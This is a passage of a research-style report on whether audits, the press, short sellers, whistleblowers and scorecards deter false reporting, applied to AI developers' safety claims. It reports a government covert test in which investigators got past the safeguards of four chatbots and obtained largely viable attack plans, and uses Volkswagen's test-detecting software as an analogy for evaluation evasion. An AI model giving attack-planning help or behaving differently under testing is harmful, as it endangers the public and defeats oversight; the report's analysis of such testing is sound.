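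Avis and colleagues then estimated why corruption fell. Voters might replace corrupt mayors with better ones, or mayors might behave because they feared the voters or the courts. An audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. In their model, the legal consequences mayors expected explain 72% of the reduction in corruption. Other factors, including voters choosing better politicians, explain the remaining 28%.

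This split depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8% figure, which comes directly from the lottery. Avis and colleagues got very similar results from a version of the model in which mayors learn about the costs of an audit instead of its probability. In their simulations, raising legal costs by 10% reduces corruption by 9.8%. In Tsebelis's inspection game, a larger penalty has no such effect because inspectors respond by checking less. A public lottery makes that response harder because the number of audits doesn't depend on how honest officials think mayors have become.

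A separate Brazilian experiment tested the announced threat of an audit more directly. According to Avis and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig (2015) studied 120 municipalities that learned in 2009 that the government would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

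Unlike Olken, Avis and colleagues had no independent measure of theft and relied on what the auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide corruption would look like one who had given it up. The researchers tested whether mayors had become better at hiding corruption and found no evidence of it. They also found no reduction in mismanagement, so the audits seem to have reduced deliberate wrongdoing more than honest error.

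The effect may not have reached far below the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats under the same audits and found only one short-run improvement, in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising because Brazilian law also allows severe penalties for corrupt bureaucrats. If the same happened in a company, a threat aimed at its executives might do little to change how staff prepare a report.

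### Reports that arrive before an election

In Puerto Rico, deterrence depended on when the public would see the findings. The government has routinely audited municipalities since the 1950s, and it publishes the findings and passes them to the media (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Some reports come out before an election and others too late for voters to use.

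*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities audited before the election. Mayors there were also more likely to win re-election. But later audits found no less corruption in those municipalities than in others.

Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who were "responsive but corruptible". These mayors behaved well when voters were about to see the results, but re-electing them brought no lasting improvement. The audits therefore deterred corruption temporarily, but exposing it did not lead voters to choose more honest mayors. The audits were useful because they came shortly before a decision the mayor cared about.

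Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors could not anticipate their audits because a lottery decided who was audited. Puerto Rico's schedule was more predictable, which may help explain why the reduction faded there. An AI developer that expected close scrutiny only before a major launch or a share sale might likewise report carefully then and less carefully for the rest of the year.

Audits in Puerto Rico also had the opposite effect on neighbouring municipalities from those in Brazil. According to the draft paper *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), reported corruption by mayors and vice mayors rose by 51% where two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities had a timely audit. Because the two results conflict, it is unsafe to assume that exposing one AI company will make its competitors more honest.

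### How far the results apply to AI developers

The results probably carry over best to claims that a second evaluator can retest. In Gujarat, the backchecks used the same equipment and procedures at the same place, only days after the audit. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a released AI model in much the same way. If evaluators had secure pay, knew their work might be randomly backchecked, and could trigger a real penalty, false benchmark claims would probably become rarer.

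Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to repeat. Reruns of Meta's cyber tests showed that better elicitation can turn a very low score into a perfect one. Honest evaluators' scores can therefore differ by more than a dishonest evaluator would dare to falsify a score. Paying evaluators when their scores agree might then reward them for using the customary method rather than finding the model's true ability.

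Other claims by AI developers can't be checked as directly as a road can by digging a hole in it. A second inspector can't measure a promise to pause development in future, and can only partly test a claim that security would stop a skilled thief. Auditors could examine the company's records, but in Indonesia that mostly turned up procedural faults. Stricter checks on benchmarks might also lead developers to exaggerate these less testable claims instead, much as Indonesian officials may have replaced some of the theft from the roads with favours to relatives.

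An experiment on AI developers would also have far fewer companies to study. Even with hundreds of factories, Duflo and colleagues could only just distinguish the fall in pollution from chance. Suppose an experimenter chose three of six AI developers at random for monitoring. There are 20 ways to choose them, so even if monitoring had no effect, the three monitored companies would be the three most accurate 5% of the time. Any other result would be weaker evidence that monitoring works. It would make more sense to choose claims at random within each company, as Brazil's auditors do with projects within a municipality.

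Auditors also depend more on each client when there are few developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and hundreds of factories, so no single factory mattered much to an auditor's future. An AI evaluator that offends one of six possible clients risks losing more of its future business, even if a central pool pays the fee. Random assignment may also take more time, because an evaluator has to learn a complicated company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

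Penalties may be harder to impose on a large company. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories at least once. A government would probably hesitate to shut down an AI service that thousands of businesses rely on. But auditing every major release is more practical when there are few developers, and a company with investors may fear embarrassment more than a village head does.

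AI developers can also make their reports more accurate by claiming less, which the Indonesian villages could not do. A village had to account for its whole grant, and its accounts seem to have become more accurate because it spent more on the road. A developer can improve its safeguards, but it can also weaken its claim about them or leave the claim out. Only the Gujarat study offers much evidence on failure to report. Nearly a third of the factories in that study filed nothing, even though the law required a report.

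## Evidence on journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers in other industries

A government can assign auditors at random, but journalists, whistleblowers and short sellers (investors who bet that a company's share price will fall) choose their own targets. Most research on these groups therefore starts from frauds that were caught, which makes it poorly suited to measuring how much fraud they deter.

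Two of the studies below compare companies' conduct under stronger and weaker scrutiny, so they could in principle detect deterrence. One covers the closure of local newspapers, and the other a US experiment with short selling. A study of the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen estimates how likely misconduct is to be detected, but not how that likelihood affects conduct. The remaining evidence, on large US corporate frauds, Volkswagen's diesel cars and 30 well-known whistleblowers, only records who discovered the misconduct.

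### Who uncovers large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

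In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

| Who uncovered the fraud | Share of cases | What they gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Of those who gave their names, 82% said they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Profits when the share price fell, but their identities are unknown |
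| Financial analysts | About 14% | No more promotions than other analysts, but fewer demotions |
| Journalists | 13% | 18% won promotion within a year, compared with 10% of similar journalists |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors who missed a fraud |
| The US securities regulator (SEC) | 7% | Not studied |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to catch fraud, together found fewer cases than employees and short sellers did. Dyck and colleagues think this is partly because employees learn about fraud in the course of their normal work, while an outsider has to look for it. Journalists' share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by fines and settlements, presumably because a scoop about a huge fraud at a famous company does more for a journalist's career. This fits the expectation that an AI company's dramatic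 claims will attract more checking than the dull parts of its system cards.

Money also seems to motivate whistleblowers. A US law lets people who reveal fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits.

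The evidence on legal protection is less clear. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for whistleblowers, the share of frauds uncovered by employees fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues take this as a sign that the protection did not encourage employees to come forward. But the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which lowered everyone else's combined share. Among the frauds that auditors did not uncover, the employees' share fell only from about 19% to 17%. The protection may have done little, but the drop in the employees' overall share is not good evidence that it failed.

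Dyck and colleagues say that their data can't show how well anyone prevents fraud. An auditor who deterred every client from fraud would have none to uncover, and so would appear ineffective in their table.

### How much fraud nobody catches

A list of exposed frauds also leaves out the ones that stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate how many there were by studying the clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion, and they soon had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to look hard for old problems, and journalists and short sellers were looking too.

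The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud at the same rate as other companies, which we can call F. The second is that the extra scrutiny revealed all of it. If d is the normal detection probability, then

- the share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud is F × 1, and
- the share of other companies with a revealed fraud is F × d.

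Dividing the second by the first gives d, even though nobody knows F.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies in each group and 100 in each have committed fraud. If investigators find all 100 frauds among the former Andersen clients and 33 among the other companies, the normal detection probability is 33%. If they find only 80 of the 100 at the former Andersen clients, the same calculation gives 33/80, or 41%, which is above the true 33%. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the detection probability.

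Their best estimate is that one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The figure depends on what counts as fraud. It is 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected and 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

On eight measures of detected or suspected fraud from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies, which supports the first assumption despite the firm's reputation. The second assumption is harder to judge. If the Enron scandal led to tougher checks on every company, the true detection probability in normal times was even lower than one-third. But nervous new auditors may have reported borderline accounting that was not fraud, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was.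 The lawsuits settled without a verdict, so nobody established intent.

To exclude deterrence, Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when companies did not know that extra scrutiny was coming. Deterrence models can still use their result as the probability of detection. If that probability is one-third, a company that keeps the gain from a false report is deterred only if it expects to lose about three times that gain when caught.

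Researchers could try something similar with AI companies if old claims suddenly became easier to check, perhaps because a developer released a model it had kept private. They could compare the errors outsiders then found in claims about that model with those found in claims about models that stayed private. The comparison would be fair only if the developer's choice of which model to release was unrelated to how honest the earlier claims were.

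### What happens when a local newspaper closes

Better evidence of deterrence comes from places that lost a monitor. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) uses data on 26,450 violations of federal rules, including those on workplace safety, pollution and pay, between 2000 and 2017. The violations occurred at 10,647 factories, shops and other facilities belonging to public companies in the United States. The paper compares the change in violations at facilities whose local newspaper closed with the change at facilities elsewhere.

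In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious or went on longer before anyone stopped them.

Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that the government detected, but this limitation strengthens the case for deterrence. If losing a newspaper had only made violations harder to detect, the number on record should have fallen. It rose, so conduct probably got worse, and by more than the figures show. This reasoning would fail if government agencies had stepped up inspections after a closure. However, releases of toxic chemicals also rose, and a release can appear in the data without any agency imposing a penalty.

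A town in economic decline might lose its newspaper and have more violations for the same underlying reason. Heese and colleagues made three checks for this:

- The increase was concentrated at facilities of large companies or those with a lot of local press coverage, even though less prominent companies in the same county faced the same economy.
- It was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, where no other paper could take over the monitoring.
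- It appeared when they looked only at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Craigslist had no obvious reason to affect a factory's safety record.

These checks make a fairly convincing case that local newspapers had been preventing some misconduct. This suggests that even a monitor with a conflict of interest can deter misconduct, because local papers depend on local companies for advertising, and earlier research had found that they slant their coverage in those companies' favour.

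Only a small part of the rule-breaking in the study is misreporting, though. A newspaper can learn about an injury from a worker or about a spill from a neighbour. Few people outside an AI company would notice that it had run a weak test for dangerous capabilities, so losing a newspaper that covered the company might have less effect on what the company reports.

### The short-selling experiment

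Short sellers are the closest equivalent to rival companies that researchers have been able to study, because both profit when a company's reputation falls. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Someone who discovers that a company's accounts are false can make a lot of money this way.

US stock exchanges used to restrict short sales while a share's price was falling. In 2005 the SEC lifted these restrictions for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000 stock index, choosing roughly every third company on a ranked list, and left them in place for the rest. This pilot lasted until July 2007, when the SEC removed the restrictions for all companies. According to a 2017 summary from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, earlier research had shown that short sellers can spot manipulated earnings. The open question was whether the prospect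 of short selling deters companies from manipulating them.

Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found evidence that the threat of short selling prevents new manipulation and helps expose old fraud. During the experiment, discretionary accruals fell at the pilot companies. These accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement about when to count income and costs, and unusually high ones can be a sign that managers are making profits look better than they are. The pilot companies also became less likely to narrowly beat an earnings target, and were more likely to be caught for frauds they had begun before the experiment.

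Accruals at the pilot companies returned to their earlier level when the experiment ended in 2007. This is a little odd as evidence of deterrence, because the short-selling restrictions on those companies did not come back. If short sellers had been keeping them honest, the other companies should have improved to match them once their own restrictions were lifted. Managers may have feared short sellers only while their companies were easier targets than the rest.

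Researchers have since challenged the finding on two grounds. Heath, Ringgenberg, Samadi and Werner, in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023), pointed out that researchers had tested the same pilot for effects on a great many outcomes, and that some would appear to change by chance. If the pilot had no effect on anything and researchers tested 60 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, three would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be about 95%. They concluded that many of the published results may be false positives. This is a reason to require stronger evidence from the whole group of studies, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

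Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, also questioned whether lifting the restrictions could have changed managers' behaviour. By 2005 the rules delayed a short sale by minutes at most, which hardly matters to someone who plans to hold the position for months. The number of shares sold short did not rise at the pilot companies relative to the others, and their share prices did not fall.

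There is little sign that managers feared the experiment. Black and colleagues searched the business press and every comment letter the SEC received about it, and found no sign of opposition from managers. They contrast this with 1993, when companies appealed to Congress over a proposed accounting rule on stock options. They also re-examined the main findings of four prominent studies of the experiment, including the one by Fang and colleagues, using a sample closer to the companies actually in it, and found minimal support for the effects those studies reported.

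This leaves little of the case for deterrence. The companies were chosen fairly, and short-sale trading volume did increase, but the fall in accruals now looks fragile. The finding that more older frauds surfaced has a similar weakness, since it is hard to see why they would unless investors with bad news had become more active. But the pilot can't show that short sellers fail to deter misreporting, because it barely changed what they could do.

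Even a clear result would have been only limited evidence about rival AI developers. Short sellers can profit within days, have no AI model for the target to criticise in return, and may gain from a scandal that hurts the whole industry if they have bet against other companies too. They therefore lack most of a rival's reasons to keep quiet. But short selling requires traded shares, which a privately held developer doesn't have, and an investor who works from public documents might never notice that a safety test was too easy, while a rival would be more likely to.

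### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how an unexpected test can expose a deception that official tests could not detect. US regulators approved diesel cars based on a standard laboratory test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

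In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions during ordinary driving, using portable equipment. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The research group had expected the American versions of these cars to be clean and had hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

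The engineers published their results in 2014, having found a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the cheating software.

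The outside test worked because Volkswagen's engineers had not prepared for it. More frequent official tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars were designed to pass them. This supports testing AI models in ways the developer can't predict. It also shows why a monitor needs support from someone with power over the company. Without the threat to next year's sales, Volkswagen might have gone on blaming technical problems.

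The Volkswagen case is discouraging but limited evidence on deterrence. The company's main US settlement in 2016 was worth up to $14.7 billion, and a loss of that size should have deterred anyone who thought exposure was likely, so its managers presumably thought it was unlikely. But we can't infer from one company that cheated how many others stayed honest because they feared an outside test.

### Whistleblowers and a proposed AI office

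Employees were the largest group in the fraud study, and they may be even more important in AI, where much of the evidence never leaves the company. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past cases to learn how a government office could encourage employees to come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, using interviews and news reports, and they give a range where the facts were unclear.

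At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of 17% to 30%. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% had reported outside it by their last, which suggests that internal channels often failed them.

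Beri and Baker found some moral motive in at least 87% of cases and a financial one in only 27%. They don't conclude that rewards are unimportant, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The comparison between healthcare and other industries is better evidence on whether rewards matter, since it includes many employees who had a realistic chance of getting one. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. The reward should be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

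Beri and Baker also recommend banning retaliation, offering witness protection to people threatened with violence, and allowing anonymous reports. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. They think the low number partly reflects how the sample was drawn, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story. An AI office would also need enough staff to sort good reports from bad ones. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and only 47 people received an award.

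This sample is a reasonable source of ideas about what whistleblowers go through, but it can't show whether whistleblowing deters wrongdoing. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, it contains only people who succeeded in getting a report out, and mostly famous ones. It leaves out any company that behaved well because it feared its staff would report it. Suppose a reward scheme persuaded 90 of 100 dishonest companies to become honest. A researcher who sampled famous cases would draw only from the other 10, so the scheme would look like a failure.

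The same problem affects the study's figures on repeat whistleblowing. At least 67% of the cases involved an organisation that had already been the subject of whistleblowing, and at least 53% involved one that would be again. Most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, and one, the US National Security Agency, appears three times. Organisations that large could improve a great deal after being exposed and still produce another whistleblower, so the figures don't show that they learned nothing from exposure.

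## Repeated audits and scorecards of AI companies

Whistleblowers and journalists usually catch a company once. To learn whether it changed afterwards, someone has to assess it again using the same criteria, and preferably compare it with companies that nobody had criticised.

### Face-analysis products named in an audit

The closest thing in AI to that comparison dates from 2018. That February, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese brand, on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries, and named the companies in the results. The products rarely made mistakes about lighter-skinned men but were wrong about darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time.

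*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test that August and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Product | Named in the first audit | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
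| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Raji and Buolamwini found that all three named companies released updates within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Most scorecards cannot provide similar evidence that the products themselves improved.

The main weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The researchers didn't choose the named companies at random, and Microsoft and IBM may already have had better versions on the way. IBM's product was only 5.5 points better than Kairos's, so much of the contrast comes from Microsoft and Face++. Because the second audit used the same portraits, a company could have improved on well-lit official photographs without improving on pictures taken in the street.

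Amazon and Kairos could read in the press that three competitors had been embarrassed by a particular fault, yet six months later both still had it. Exposure seems to have prompted repairs at the companies it named without scaring the others into checking their own products, which is discouraging for deterrence. This reading is tentative because it rests on only two companies that had not been named, with no earlier scores for comparison.

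### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that other products can build on. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make these models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets one point for each specified piece of information it publishes, such as where its training data came from or how it tested for risks. The scores don't measure whether the information is true.

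Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* presented the index's first edition, in which ten companies scored between 12 and 54, with an average of 37. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, hoped the comparison would motivate companies to publish more.

The second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in May 2024, used the same 100 indicators as the first, and the average score rose to 58. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. But the method had changed, because the researchers now asked companies to report on every indicator instead of searching for the information themselves. Companies could earn points for information they had never published before, and they did so on 16.6 indicators on average, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,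 2025). Disclosure still improved, but that may owe as much to companies being asked as to their fear of a bad score.

In the third edition, published in December 2025 and still the latest, the average fell about 17 points, to 40.69. Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while several high scorers from 2024 dropped out. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of the earlier progress, which is partly right, since the nine companies in both editions fell about 6 points, from about 55 to about 49.

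Six companies have appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only 9 were unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would have to disclose something useful. Four of the six companies in the table scored higher on this stricter test than on the easier one in 2023, so they may well be more open now than they were then. OpenAI and Meta scored much lower, but this could reflect the stricter test rather than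 less disclosure.

The specific disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Fewer companies described the stages of training in 2025 than in 2024. The researchers also approached more companies in 2025, 23 instead of 19, but only 7 prepared a report, down from 14. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer.

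The researchers used public information to write reports for six companies that had not sent one. Two of these, Anthropic and Mistral, had sent reports in 2024. Anthropic's score fell by only 5 points, but Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, probably in part because it had not sent a report. The other large fall was at Meta, which did send one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts Meta's score at 31, down from 60.

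There are some signs that companies had learned to score well without disclosing much useful information. The old rules gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however incomplete, and Wan and colleagues concluded that some of the answers they had rewarded were useless. Under the new rule, companies have to say which capabilities they specifically trained for. Scores still depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. After the researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

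Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished fourth to eighth out of 13, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers like these try to avoid the bottom but see little benefit in reaching the top. The three leaders, IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers take on some of the risk of a model they build into their products and have reason to ask questions about it. If those questions explain the leaders' high scores, pressure from customers does more for transparency than a public ranking does.

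Even a company with a high score may also publish results that outsiders can't check. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests when they released their models, but only two supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only four published risk tests on release, and only IBM made its risk tests repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model might have seen the answers. Companies have an incentive to publish less about risks than about capabilities, since a published risk may end up in a lawsuit.

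### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosures. It has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The institute collects evidence from public sources and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F in several areas, and the overall grade is an average of these.

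In the newest edition, of July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company got an A in any area. The table compares the overall grades, taken from the South Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), with those from earlier editions for five of the six companies that have appeared in every edition. The newspaper gives no grade for the sixth, the Chinese developer Z.ai.

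| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

All five companies improved between the first edition and the third, but this is weak evidence that the index caused the improvement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many AI companies had promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and several frameworks appeared between the first edition and the second. The panel and the evidence it considers have also changed between editions, and letter grades depend on how strict the reviewers are, so a move from C+ to C could easily occur without any change at the company.

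The written findings for July 2026 are more worrying than the grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, which the evaluators called "moving the goalposts". These were promises to stop development if risks reached a certain level, and a company that drops such a promise can no longer be caught breaking it. The institute fears that the weakened commitments will press other companies to lower their standards too, as 민 reports.

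Weakening a promise seems to have had little effect on companies' grades. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and kept its C+, and Meta's grade went up. A single grade that averages six areas can hide a retreat in one of them. Krishan (2026) similarly notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led in five of the six areas even though the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements".

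Not answering the questionnaire, on the other hand, may have lowered companies' grades. Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba did not answer, and the first three took the bottom three places, each with an F. The index grades companies that stay silent, whereas the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model leaves them alone. But an F for a company that did not answer could reflect poor safety, poor documentation or both. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops its models, which users can download and modify.

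Like other watchdogs, the institute has an interest in the result, and its president, Max Tegmark, used the July grades to argue that voluntary promises are not enough. Outside reviewers give the grades, which reduces the risk of bias, but the institute organises the grading and gathers the evidence they read.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to take steps such as testing models before release, reporting their limitations and protecting them from theft. Sixteen companies had signed by the summer of 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere scored all 16 on what they had made public by the end of that year, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

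The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 had published no evidence that they were keeping their promise to protect the weights. Some may have had excellent security without disclosing it, so the study measures evidence of compliance and can't count broken promises.

In the transparency index a year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies described their protections against theft, partly because some had disclosed them for the first time in answer to the index. The two lists of companies differ, so the rise from 5 of 16 to 8 of 13 is only a rough comparison, and it does not show that any company's security improved. It does suggest that some companies had not disclosed their protections earlier because nobody had asked about them specifically. Anthropic and Google,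 which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both answered this question.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year for certain automated tools they use to choose between job applicants. Employers must also post a summary of the results, including how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

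For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

That figure doesn't measure how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Economists expect employers to stay silent when outsiders can't tell the reason for their silence. An employer with a bad result has another reason to keep quiet, since a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue, and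 the fine is small by comparison.

The city department in charge mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, so few of them could have complained. Some who tried may have failed, because three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

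Comparing 1 with 17 suggests the department had roughly a 6% chance of detecting a violation, if all 17 were real. With a $500 fine, even near-certain detection might not have persuaded an employer to post a damaging audit. New York's case shows that a duty to publish achieves little when hardly anyone checks and the people harmed can't see what to complain about. It is weaker evidence about AI developers that everyone knows are covered by a law.

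### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They wanted to know whether a malicious person could get useful help planning an attack. The GAO chose not to reveal which product gave which result. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says the GAO's report is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November.

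The GAO randomly assigned two products to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to an economic-damage scenario. Safeguards activated on all four, but investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, the GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". The plans also contained errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date with no matching event, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports.

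The companies raised several objections:

- Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). It also complained that the GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit.
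- OpenAI said the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what investigators had added. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information someone could use in an attack.
- Google said the tests involved earlier models.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that the GAO had used paid US accounts, which it treats as less risky than free or foreign ones, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) recounts.

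Anthropic's objection about the missing baseline is a good one, because a plan is a smaller problem if a library could also supply it. The other objections do little to rebut the main finding that the safeguards could be defeated. But that finding doesn't prove misreporting. Anthropic, for one, says it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail.

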